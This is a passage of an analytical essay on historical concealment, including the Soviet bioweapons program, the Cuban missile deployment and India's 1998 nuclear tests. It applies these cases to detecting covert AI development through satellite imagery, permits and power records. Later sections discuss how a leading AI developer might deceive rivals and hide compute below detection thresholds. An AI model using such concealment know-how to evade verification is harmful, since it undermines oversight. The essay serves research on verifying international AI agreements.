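Insiders filled some of these gaps. German scientists who had worked in the Soviet program provided much of the early information about its sites and methods. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, has published records that include an eyewitness account of a 1955 nuclear test. Analysts later concluded from this account that the device tested was the first Soviet two-stage hydrogen bomb.

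### Weapons inside a medicine industry

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. American and Soviet negotiators had dropped a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspection from the original British draft. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the Central Committee's approval of a massive expansion of the Soviet program to the end of 1971, a few months before the signing.

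Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas spent years interviewing the program's former scientists for a history they published in 2012. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), which draws largely on that work, describes two government edicts. The first, a top-secret edict in 1971, gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. The second, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, so the weapons program's cover was based on a real national effort to catch up with Western biology.

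The Soviet biological weapons program was also very large. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) counts 52 sites under Biopreparat, including some workshops and garages, and says civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of them. It estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height, with another 15,000 at the Ministry of Defense's own sites. Leitenberg and Zilinskas give a matching total of 65,000, according to the *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of their book, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

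Such a site would have looked like a pharmaceutical plant from above. The same kinds of vessels grow bacteria for vaccines and for weapons, and they don't need a thousand megawatts of power. The program also kept much of its capacity in reserve. Leitenberg describes at least seven or eight plants that together could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of receiving an order. Before the order, rivals would have had no stockpile of that size to find.

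Few people knew the full extent of the Soviet biological weapons program. Because it broke a treaty, the government classified it more highly than nuclear weapons and created a special clearance for it. Even senior managers at Biopreparat did not learn how the leadership made its decisions.

### An outbreak with two explanations

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, the city whose control room Reeves had studied, began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies came to suspect that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city, but only after press reports of a disaster reached the West some months later. According to the National Security Archive, these reports sent American analysts back to satellite images and intercepts from the previous spring, where they found signs that possibly supported the story. Nobody had previously treated these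 signs as indicators of anything.

Even then the agencies disagreed. In a secret paper that the State Department has since published as *Intelligence Assessment*, an interagency committee found a high probability that the Sverdlovsk facility still had an active weapons program. The State Department dissented. It accepted that the accident had involved biological weapons stocks but did not think this was adequate evidence of current production. The dispute was about the facility's purpose, which neither side could settle from outside. The Soviet explanation that contaminated meat caused the outbreak lasted for years. In *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, Einsel (April 1988) told the deputy director of central intelligence about a public meeting on it at the National Academy of Sciences, with more to follow at Johns Hopkins and Harvard.

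Establishing the cause of the outbreak required going there to map the cases. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian and American researchers spent two years interviewing survivors and studying Russian health records. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone stretching south from the military facility, and that livestock had died farther along the same line. The zone ran parallel to a northerly wind that had blown shortly before the outbreak, as expected if the air had carried the spores. Bad meat would have made people ill wherever it was sold. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a 2026 review, attributes the leak to a clogged exhaust filter that workers had removed and not replaced. It gives the Soviet count of 96 cases and 66 deaths, but the true toll is unknown, and the KGB reportedly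 destroyed most of the hospital records.

The laboratory belonged to the Ministry of Defense. Identifying it as the source in 1979 would still have revealed little about Biopreparat, whose sites looked civilian.

### What the defectors knew

Vladimir Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad that officially worked on "ultra pure" biological preparations. He defected to Britain in 1989, in March according to Zilinskas and in late October according to Leitenberg. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed a biological weapons effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Kanatjan Alibekov, now better known as Ken Alibek, had been a senior deputy director of Biopreparat. He defected in 1992, added many details, and helped convince the American and British governments that the work was still going on.

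By then the purpose of Biopreparat had stayed hidden for about fifteen years. If the program's workforce averaged half its peak from 1974 to 1989, it had one known defector in about 490,000 person-years, or two per million people per year. This is half of Grimes's lowest leak rate and about one five-hundredth of the rate of spying at Los Alamos. If only a tenth of the employees knew what they were working on, the rate among those who knew was twenty per million, still far below Los Alamos. Western services may have had sources they never disclosed, but closed borders and a powerful secret police probably did much to protect the secret.

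The program continued after it was discovered. The United States and Britain protested in March 1990, and their leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the program existed. Documents that Hoffman (2010) published show that Soviet leaders debated how to cover it up, and Leitenberg is certain from such records that Gorbachev knew. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and promised to stop, but three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote. Russian officials have since said that the program was purely defensive.

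The insiders' knowledge also had limits. Davis writes that missiles with plague warheads were ready for launch before 1985, while Leitenberg says that no evidence was found of an intercontinental missile with such a warhead. Many of the scientists, when asked how the military meant to use the weapons, said the target would have been China. Zilinskas treats these answers as educated guesses because nobody he and Leitenberg interviewed had the clearance to know. An insider could reveal that the work was military without knowing when or against whom the leadership would use the weapons.

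### Power and purpose in AI

Electricity explains only part of the difference between the two cases. The United States searched intensively for Soviet nuclear plants, but after 1972 Western governments closed intelligence desks for biological weapons and cut their budgets. Davis calls this "nuclear blindness", the belief that only a weapon's explosive power matters. A determined search might have exposed Biopreparat earlier. The centrifuge plant at Novouralsk is better evidence that a small signature aids concealment, because analysts were looking hard at the right site and still missed the centrifuges. A large signature doesn't guarantee discovery, though, as Iraq's undetected enrichment work before 1991 shows.

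Like a diffusion plant, an AI data center uses a lot of power, and analysts can estimate its size from that use. But its purpose would be even easier to hide than Biopreparat's was. Biopreparat had to pass off mostly military sites as civilian ones, whereas an AI company's work could be overwhelmingly commercial until shortly before a decisive act. A data center that already held the necessary software could also change over much faster than the Soviet mobilization plants, which might have needed months.

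Power use is also a weaker guide to AI capability than it was to uranium output, because newer chips do more computing per watt and better algorithms get more out of each computation. A sudden advance in algorithms could have the same effect as the centrifuge. Rivals who had already measured a building's power supply might keep judging the project by what the old method could produce with it. They would probably need a source inside the company, or access to its computers, to discover the advance. A leading company in an open society could hardly expect its employees to be as silent as Biopreparat's.

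When inspectors cannot tell what a facility is for, a state with nothing to hide also has trouble proving it. The United States ended its offensive biological program after 1969. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured the former weapons buildings, which cancer researchers were about to take over, and the Soviet health minister complained that the visit was superficial. KGB briefers kept telling Soviet weapons scientists that the American program continued, and an advocate of the Soviet program could say that the work had moved to companies and universities. For a time the FBI and the US Army encouraged the suspicion by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret program through a double agent. Leitenberg concludes that these reports did not affect the Soviet decision. But no laboratory tour could have proved that the Americans had stopped, and a leader in AI with no plan for a decisive act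 would find it just as hard to prove that by showing rivals its data centers.

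## Deception in practice: Soviet missiles in Cuba and India's 1998 nuclear tests

General Groves relied mostly on denial, or keeping a rival from seeing what is there. The FBI's false reports to Moscow were deception, or leading a rival to believe something false about what it sees. A large covert effort needs both, because nobody can hide all of it and the visible part has to look innocent. In 1962 the Soviet Union shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba under elaborate cover, and an American spy plane photographed them five weeks after the first ones arrived. In 1998 India prepared nuclear tests at a site that American intelligence was already watching, and the tests surprised Washington.

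### Two rules for deceivers

*Maskirovka* is the Russian term for denial and deception. *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002), a study by a former American intelligence officer, describes the aim of *maskirovka* as misleading an enemy about the nature, scope and timing of an operation. The term covers everything from camouflage nets to planning a whole campaign, and some Russian officers and professors of military science specialize in it.

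The US military's manual *Military Deception* (2012) puts more weight on what the enemy does than on what the enemy believes. Planners pick a target who has the authority to make the decision they want, then write a story for that person to believe and choose the channels that will carry it. If the target believes the story but doesn't make that decision, the deception has failed. A leader preparing a decisive act would mostly want rivals to do nothing because they see no reason to strike, strengthen their defenses or speed up their own programs.

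The reading list in the manual, *JP 3-13.4*, includes Barton Whaley's book on Hitler's surprise attack on the Soviet Union, Michael Handel's studies of deception in the Second World War, and a collection on strategic denial and deception by Roy Godson and James Wirtz. Whaley treated every deception as a mixture of hiding something real and showing something false. An appendix to the manual lists eleven maxims, two of which bear directly on covert projects.

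Magruder's principle holds that it is easier to help a target keep an existing belief than to change it. In 1944 the Americans expected the Germans to stay on the defensive, and the Germans gave their planned Ardennes offensive a codename that suggested a defensive operation, "Watch on the Rhine".

A little probability explains why the principle works. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of missiles in Cuba at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. New evidence should change those odds as follows:

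new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if there are missiles ÷ chance of seeing it if there are none)

If an analyst puts the chance of missiles at 5%, a rumor that is twice as likely if there are missiles raises it to about 10%. The same rumor would take an analyst who started at 50% to 67%. A photograph that is a thousand times as likely if there are missiles would take even the first analyst to 98%. So when the target already believes there are no missiles, the deceiver only has to prevent such a photograph and find innocent explanations for the rumors. Changing the target's mind would require manufacturing evidence as convincing as the photograph.

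The other maxim is Jones's dilemma, named after R. V. Jones, a British scientific intelligence officer in the Second World War. Deception gets harder as the target gains more sources that could reveal the truth, but the lie becomes more convincing with each source the deceiver manipulates. If ten sources are independent and a deceiver has a 90% chance of fooling each one, the chance of fooling all ten is only about 35%. Deceivers can improve their chances by closing some channels, as the Cuban government did in the fall of 1962 when it barred foreign reporters and embassy staff from traveling outside Havana.

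### Operation Anadyr

Nikita Khrushchev decided in the spring of 1962 to put medium- and intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Cuba, about 90 miles from Florida. The General Staff had five officers plan the deployment without secretaries, and a colonel with good handwriting wrote out the proposal. Couriers carried every message about the deployment, so American eavesdroppers could not intercept them. Sharaf Rashidov, an official in the discussions, said the missiles would blend in with the palm trees. Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, thought his men could install them before the Americans noticed, although Anastas Mikoyan, the first deputy prime minister, considered Biryuzov a fool.

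The planners deceived their own side first. They named the operation Anadyr, after a river and a bomber base in the Soviet far north, and told the troops only that they were going somewhere cold. Many units received skis, felt boots and fleece-lined parkas. The planners told missile engineers, who needed more detail, that they were taking missiles to an Arctic test site. When a general in Cuba asked why he had been sent winter clothing, one of the planners told him to "think like an adult", since tropical clothing could have revealed the destination.

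Defense Media Network reports that 85 ships made about 200 trips to Cuba in three months. The Soviets chartered Western ships for ordinary cargo and kept their own for weapons. Crews put tractors and cars on deck, boarded up military equipment to look like part of the ship, and covered crated missiles with metal sheets to shield them from infrared cameras. Captains learned their destination from a sealed envelope that they opened at a set point in the Atlantic. Soldiers stayed below deck by day, in temperatures of 120 degrees Fahrenheit or more.

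None of this hid the scale of the shipments to Cuba. By late August the National Security Agency had counted 57 voyages in little more than a month, and it knew that ships were declaring false ports and less cargo than they could carry. Some American experts suspected that the *Poltava*, a freighter with unusually large hatches, was carrying ballistic missiles. Radio Moscow said that the ships were bringing machine tools, wheat, farm machinery and fertilizer. Soviet diplomats had a second story for anyone who doubted this, that the weapons were purely defensive. The ambassador, Anatoli Dobrynin, gave this assurance to Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, on September 4, four days before the first missiles arrived at the port of Mariel.

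Security was worse on the island. Soviet personnel arrived as "irrigation specialists" or "machine operators" and knew nothing about either job. The missile carriers knocked down telephone poles and mailboxes in small towns, and residents talked about it. According to a former Cuban intelligence officer whom Hansen cites, the Soviets and Cubans responded by passing accurate reports to exile groups in Miami that the CIA did not trust. Cuban intelligence had also held back some 17,000 letters that mentioned the troops or missiles, and it released them to Miami in late September, expecting the CIA to ignore them.

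The CIA did ignore the exiles' reports. American analysts had already received false reports of weapons in caves and stories of Mongolian and African soldiers. As far as they could tell, the exiles would have reported missiles whether or not there were any, so another report was weak evidence that missiles were there. It is less clear how much the deliberate leaks added to the analysts' doubts, since the account of the leaks comes from a single Cuban insider and the exiles had lost their credibility independently of them.

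### The September estimate and the photographs

On September 19 the American agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate on the build-up. They accepted that missiles in Cuba would be useful to the Soviet Union but judged a deployment unlikely. As far as the analysts knew, Moscow had never put such missiles outside its own territory, and doing so would be a much greater risk than it usually took. By then the missiles had been arriving for eleven days. Sherman Kent, who was in charge of the estimate, later wrote that people often blind themselves to the truth by "going for the comforting hypothesis".

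The analysts were right that the plan was very risky, and Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles two weeks after the Americans found them. But the analysts wrongly assumed that he would see the risk as they did.

In late August, U-2 spy planes found sites for anti-aircraft missiles across Cuba. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, thought the Soviets would install such defenses only to protect something valuable, and he suspected ballistic missiles. Most of his analysts saw no need for that explanation, since Moscow had given the same anti-aircraft missiles to other friendly countries. In late September, a military analyst noticed that the sites around San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, formed a trapezoid like those that protected missile bases in the Soviet Union. The sites also made spy flights more dangerous, and officials were so worried about losing a plane that for more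 than a month they sent no U-2 over the area where the missiles were going.

A later edition of *JP 3-13.4* warns analysts against dismissing physical indicators because they conflict with assumptions about strategy. The advice would have helped in September 1962, but analysts would still have had to decide which indicators to believe, since most of the exiles' reports were wrong.

Limited human intelligence also contributed to the delay. War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba* points out that the United States had no embassy in Havana, and that its few human sources were reporting on Castro's hold on power and supporting efforts to overthrow him. An agency that doesn't suspect a plot is unlikely to have sources in the right places to detect it.

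On October 14 a U-2 flew over San Cristóbal and took 928 photographs in six minutes. Rashidov had been wrong that palm trees would hide the missiles, because there were too few to cover the site. Each launcher stood on a large concrete slab among fuel trucks, buildings and hundreds of meters of cable, with no fence around the site. The Soviets had taken great care to hide the missiles on ships and roads, but they did not try to hide them from the air until after President Kennedy announced the discovery on October 22.

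The photographs showed only part of the Soviet force in Cuba. About 41,900 Soviet troops were there by late October, roughly four times the American estimate. A ship had delivered 99 nuclear warheads on October 4, some of them for short-range rockets and cruise missiles that the troops could have used against an invasion. American intelligence saw some of the launchers, but American officials learned only some thirty years later that the warheads for them had arrived. During the crisis, the United States prepared air strikes and an invasion. Kennedy knew that the missiles existed and what they were for, but because he did not know about the troops' nuclear weapons, he could have sent an army into a nuclear battle.

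Khrushchev had planned to announce the deployment when he visited Cuba in November, so the Soviets had to keep it secret for only a few more weeks. In February 1963 the president's intelligence advisers called the episode a "near-total intelligence surprise", but their ten-page report never mentioned deception. Hansen thinks analysts with proper training in deception could have found the missiles long before October 14. He may be right, but McCone had suspected the missiles since August and lacked proof, so more reconnaissance flights would have helped him more than another theory.

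### How India kept its date secret

India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, so other governments knew it could do so again, and its main secret in 1998 was the timing. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, Best's 1998 report for the Congressional Research Service, explains that American agencies had spotted preparations at the Pokharan test site in late 1995. Diplomats protested, and many observers think this persuaded India to call off the tests.

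India also learned from the protest that the Americans had been watching, and may have been able to infer what they had seen. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who led the official review in 1998, thought disclosures by the American ambassador and the press had probably made the next preparations somewhat harder to detect. He still thought the Americans had been right to use the intelligence, because doing so had probably prevented a test.

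In March 1998 the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) formed a government after promising in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". When American officials objected, Indian leaders replied that they were reviewing national security policy and were unlikely to do anything hasty. Meanwhile, workers at Pokharan took care to avoid preparations that satellites could easily see. Only a small circle of ministers and officials knew the plan, so some of those who reassured the Americans may have believed what they said, which would have made their denials more convincing. The tests began on May 11, less than two months after the government took office.

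Jeremiah had ten days to find out what had gone wrong. Several of his criticisms concerned collection:

- American agencies looked at Pokharan regularly but not constantly, partly because hostile states such as Iraq had first claim on satellites.
- The satellites took more pictures than analysts had time to examine. Only one analyst regularly worked on this problem.
- Human intelligence was "seriously limited", and not only in India.
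- Separate agencies ran the satellites, intercepts and spies, and nobody with enough authority directed them all at the same target.

But Jeremiah's main complaint was that people in Washington assumed the BJP would not carry out its manifesto, as Western politicians often don't, and that India would not give up trade and aid for a test. He recommended consulting more outside experts, but this probably would not have helped in 1998. Best notes that a respected scholar of India wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that spring that the BJP was unlikely to go openly nuclear. India needed hardly any deception because the Americans already believed it would not test.

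Jeremiah's team of ten analysts spent about five days reviewing the evidence and found signs that, in retrospect, might have given the tests away. But similar work had gone on at Pokharan for most of the decade, so an analyst would have had to recognize that the activity in the last few days was different. A maxim in the American manual recommends creating this problem on purpose by repeating an activity until the enemy stops reacting to it, though Jeremiah did not claim that India had done so. He divided responsibility about equally between American failings and Indian secrecy, and he doubted that a warning would have stopped the tests this time.

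### Conceal or reveal

In 1995 the United States used up part of an intelligence advantage to get a diplomatic result, and states face the same choice with weapons. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes "clandestine capabilities", which may stop working once an enemy understands them. Unlike a new tank, a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw works only until the enemy fixes the flaw. A state that conceals such a capability keeps the advantage in a war but can't use it to deter anyone. Revealing the capability may deter an attack but make the weapon useless. Claiming to have it without giving evidence might protect it, but the enemy probably won't believe the claim.

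Green and Long suggest that a government should conceal a capability if it has no other way of doing the same thing and the enemy could easily find a countermeasure. Their example is CANOPY WING, an alleged American program of the 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command. If the capability is replaceable and the enemy would be slow to respond, the government can reveal it. In 1983, for example, the United States published intercepts of Soviet air defense communications to prove that Moscow was lying about a Korean airliner it had shot down. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) uses the same two considerations to explain how states behave during long peacetime rivalries. Its main case is American submarine hunting in the Cold War, which is a fairly narrow base for a general theory.

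A state can sometimes get both benefits by showing what a weapon does and hiding how it works. The United States seems to have managed this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it reportedly fed the Soviets misleading technical details. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, thinks states can do this more often than the choice between concealing and revealing implies. He also objects to total secrecy on practical grounds, because people who never practice with a weapon under realistic conditions tend to use it badly.

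The Cubans proposed announcing the deployment to avoid an American overreaction, but Khrushchev insisted on secrecy until the missiles were in place. He wanted to announce them then, because they could not deter an invasion of Cuba while they were secret.

An AI system that could disable rivals' weapons or data centers would fit Green and Long's case for concealment very well. The leader might have only one such system, and a warned rival could repair its software or disconnect its most important computers. A leader that wanted only to deter attacks would have more reason to reveal some of the system's capabilities. But a rival couldn't tell from silence whether the leader had a decisive weapon, because a leader with nothing would also keep quiet.

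### Deceiving rivals about an AI program

Commercial AI work is far better cover than the irrigation work Khrushchev's missile specialists pretended to do in Cuba. The engineers really do build products, so the leader has to lie only about what else the system is for.

Magruder's principle may help or hurt the leader, depending on the rival. A government that thinks superintelligence is decades away, or that the leader's politicians would never dare to use it, will explain away much of the evidence without prompting, as American officials did with India. A government that already expects a bid for domination will treat the commercial explanation as a trick, and will probably disbelieve true reassurances too. The leader may face both kinds of government at once, and its own allies, investors and legislators will hear the same story. The American manual warns that such third parties may act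 on a deception meant for someone else.

Even a successful deception can provoke the wrong action. In 1944 an American deception unit simulated a build-up of tanks. The German commander believed it, thought he was about to be overrun, and attacked first.

Jones's dilemma is a more serious problem. Five officers planned Anadyr, and nobody sent a radio message about it. An AI program needs many more people and has computers that rivals can try to break into. If the developer sells its models, rivals can also buy access and test them, which gives them a source that the Americans never had in Cuba. The developer could keep its best system off the market, but it would then have to convince rivals that the models on sale were its best.

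How long a secret must last also matters. India's government had to keep its plan secret for less than two months. At the rates assumed earlier for four independent channels, a secret with a 27% chance of lasting two years has about a 90% chance of lasting two months. Short deceptions are therefore poor evidence that a long one would work, though a leader that decided late to act might need to hide the decision itself only briefly.

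The leader would have an advantage the Soviets lacked in Cuba, because a photograph of a data center would not reveal its purpose. Analysts who saw the photographs from San Cristóbal knew what the missiles were for because they knew what a Soviet missile site looked like. But Kennedy was willing to wait for proof partly because he knew what it would look like. A rival that expects no such proof might act on suspicion.

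The Indian comparison, by contrast, makes concealment look easier than it would be. American security did not depend directly on what happened at Pokharan, and Washington had only one regular analyst on the problem. A state that feared a decisive act would assign far more people, and it could use its own AI to search the kind of pictures that nobody had time to examine in 1998.

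## What satellites, permits and power records show of AI data centers

Researchers with no access to secret intelligence already search satellite images for AI data centers. In November 2025 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, opened a public database of these data centers, announced in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. At first the database covered about 15% of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A year later it covered 96 sites and an estimated 45%, though the true share could be from 30% to 78%. The rest is mostly computing power that a small team has not yet catalogued, and little of it need be secret. An intelligence service has intercepts, spies and better satellites, so it should know at least as much.

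### Finding a site and counting its fans

A search for a data center usually begins with written sources. In one example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers read that Amazon was building data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, looked through images of the county for freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. Searching for one site often turns up others. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, the researchers came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

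From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse, but it has cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation nearby. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study by a trained imagery analyst, treats a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges as a probable warehouse.

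American companies need permits for diesel generators because they pollute the air. The applications, held by local governments, give the number and size of the generators and often include blueprints. Companies have usually bought enough backup power to run the whole site, but this is less true of the largest AI data centers, so an analyst who relied on generators alone could underestimate their power capacity.

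Cooling is a better guide to power, because almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Epoch collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a total of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists the flow of cooling water, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Two formulas then lead from cooling to electricity:

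IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak overhead factor

IT power is the electricity the computing hardware needs. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The peak overhead factor adds the power that cooling and other equipment use. Epoch sets this factor at 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

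The Omaha result is unusually good. According to the manufacturers' specifications, real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice and thinks that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But Epoch tuned the model partly on the same figures it uses to check the estimates, so the checks probably make the model look somewhat better than it is. An analyst can also misidentify the equipment. Epoch once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

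Some researchers see these errors as a reason not to rely on the method. The Federation's study cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The study's own example partly supports them. Epoch's calculations for Colossus, a data center in Memphis that belongs to xAI (now SpaceXAI), ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300. Combining sources gives better estimates. Epoch had six sources for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. They put each building at between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

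Images are more reliable for following construction and checking what companies announce. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete at a data center it was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the metal frames were only nearing completion in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Images taken before the roof goes on can also show how many rows of computers a hall will hold.

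The method works in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia from an official ceremony in October 2023, when workers began clearing the land. The researchers judged that individual buildings had started running because they saw the colored smears that spinning fans leave in satellite images, water vapor over the cooling towers, and in one case cars parked in front. But even this site was publicized through the ceremony, company disclosures and a local government notice about a finished building. Epoch's margins of error are based on sites whose owners were mostly happy to publicize them, and a covert project would offer fewer documents and perhaps misleading ones.

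### From megawatts to chips

The figure of about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s covers only the servers that hold the chips. One H100 uses 700 watts, and SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimates that the other parts of the server add about 575 watts per chip. That makes 1,275 watts per chip, or 127.5 megawatts for 100,000. Epoch estimates that storage, networking and other computers add another 14%, which brings the IT power to about 145 megawatts. With cooling and other overheads, the whole facility needs between 175 and 205 megawatts.

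An analyst works in the opposite direction:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Here the server overhead is 1,275 ÷ 700, or about 1.82, and the IT overhead is 1.14. If the analyst estimates 145 megawatts from the cooling, the estimated chip count is 145,000,000 ÷ (700 × 1.82 × 1.14), or about 100,000. An error of a factor of 1.4 in the power would put the true number between 71,000 and 140,000. An error of a factor of two, the outer limit, would widen that range to between 50,000 and 200,000.

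This assumes that the analyst knows the type of chip. Epoch AI usually infers it from who owns the site and which chips that company was buying a few months before the building opened. To compare sites with different chips, Epoch divides each site's total computing performance by that of one H100 to get H100-equivalents (H100e). The table compares the example with Epoch's estimates for the three largest sites in November 2026 and for Horinger.

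| Site | IT power, megawatts | Computing power, H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example: 100,000 H100s | 145 | 100,000 | 690 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

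New Carlisle has the most electrical power, but Colossus 2 has about a third more computing capacity. A megawatt at Abilene supports about two and a half times as much computing as one at Horinger. A site measured at exactly 145 megawatts could therefore have the computing capacity of 69,000 H100 chips or of 180,000, depending on which chips it uses. The CIA had the same problem with Soviet uranium plants, because it knew more about how much power they used than about how efficiently they used it.

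The conversion from power to computing also goes out of date. A site with 100,000 H100e held the world record in September 2024. Since then the record for computing power has doubled every seven months, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electric power doubles every ten months. At these rates, the leading sites get about 43% more computing from each watt every year, so a two-year-old conversion would underestimate a new site's computing power by about half.

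### The power for a national project

A leader that wanted far more computing power than any company has would be limited by the electricity supply. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) considered a US project that pooled the private sector's chips and spent about the same share of national income as the Apollo program did at its peak, now roughly $244 billion a year. They estimated that the project could have the equivalent of about 27 million H100 chips by the end of 2027. Allowing for limits on power, it could train a model with about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

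Berg and Ho estimate that this would take 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average, but that is probably too low. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing capacity, 27 million H100e would need about 23 gigawatts, more than the 15.1 gigawatts at all 96 sites in Epoch's database combined. Chips sold in 2027 should be more efficient than those in Colossus 2. But Berg and Ho also assumed 40% utilization, which seems to have lowered their power estimate in proportion, and a site needs enough power for its busiest hours. Epoch itself now says that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

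Builders can finish a data center much faster than its power supply. Berg and Ho report that xAI built Colossus in just over four months, while historical precedent suggests that a power plant of more than 3 gigawatts takes about five years. In May 2025 the Memphis utility was supplying Colossus with 150 megawatts and expected to add another 150 that fall. xAI also ran gas turbines on the site. According to the Federation's study, aerial photographs showed 35 of them by April 2025, when the company had permits for 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. 404 Media reports that xAI put turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner.

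Berg and Ho think a government could avoid most of the delay. American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first, to claim that capacity or to take power from existing plants. This might be fast enough, but it would make secrecy harder because utilities, turbine makers and other customers would learn that another buyer had taken priority. The plants and power lines would also be easy to see from above. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that builders could bury transmission lines, but that this would take a long time and satellites would show the digging.

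### Sites that outsiders miss

Epoch generally lists only sites that will reach at least 100 megawatts of IT power, and it says that smaller ones are harder to find and add up to a significant amount. With the chips used in Colossus 2, a site just below that threshold could hold the equivalent of nearly 120,000 H100 chips, more than any data center had in September 2024.

Other researchers think satellites can detect smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the practical limit at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e. This estimate relies on a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images of buildings. The program identified every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The reason is again cooling, since a 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings with less than about 18,500 square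 meters of floor space have a cooling tower. At one megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A site of 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter container.

The two limits differ because they apply to different tasks. Clymer's program evaluated pictures of particular buildings, whereas somebody searching a whole country first has to know where to look. According to the Federation's study, ordinary satellite pictures are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, even large ones. The search would be even harder if someone were deliberately hiding the site.

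Thermal images and power records can help find AI data centers, but they can also point to the wrong buildings. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared imaging as particularly promising for finding concealed sites, because chips give off so much heat. But *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports on a thermal image that shows heat from a 700-megawatt Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. A data center appears in utility records as a large load that hardly changes between day and night, but so do cold stores, some factories and Bitcoin mines, of which the US government has identified 137. A rival state would also have to be given the records or steal them.

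Underground and military sites are harder to judge. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that a state might be able to generate substantial power in secret. One such reactor could supply the 100,000 H100s in the example, but a national project of 7.4 gigawatts would need about 37 reactors of 200 megawatts each. Security around a base would keep out casual observers, but foreign services already watch military bases, and the site would still have to release the chips' heat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that images will be of little use against underwater sites, or others whose operators hide them well.

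A leader could also spread its work across many sites. Twenty 50-megawatt sites would together have about as much power as New Carlisle, and each would be well below Epoch's usual threshold. Training one model across distant sites is harder than training it in one building, because the chips must exchange data over slower connections, but it doesn't require one enormous power supply. More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If each had a 90% chance of staying hidden, the chance that all twenty stayed hidden would be only about 12%. But a rival that found one might take it for an ordinary small data center, and would learn little about the other nineteen.

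### The same chips on a secret task

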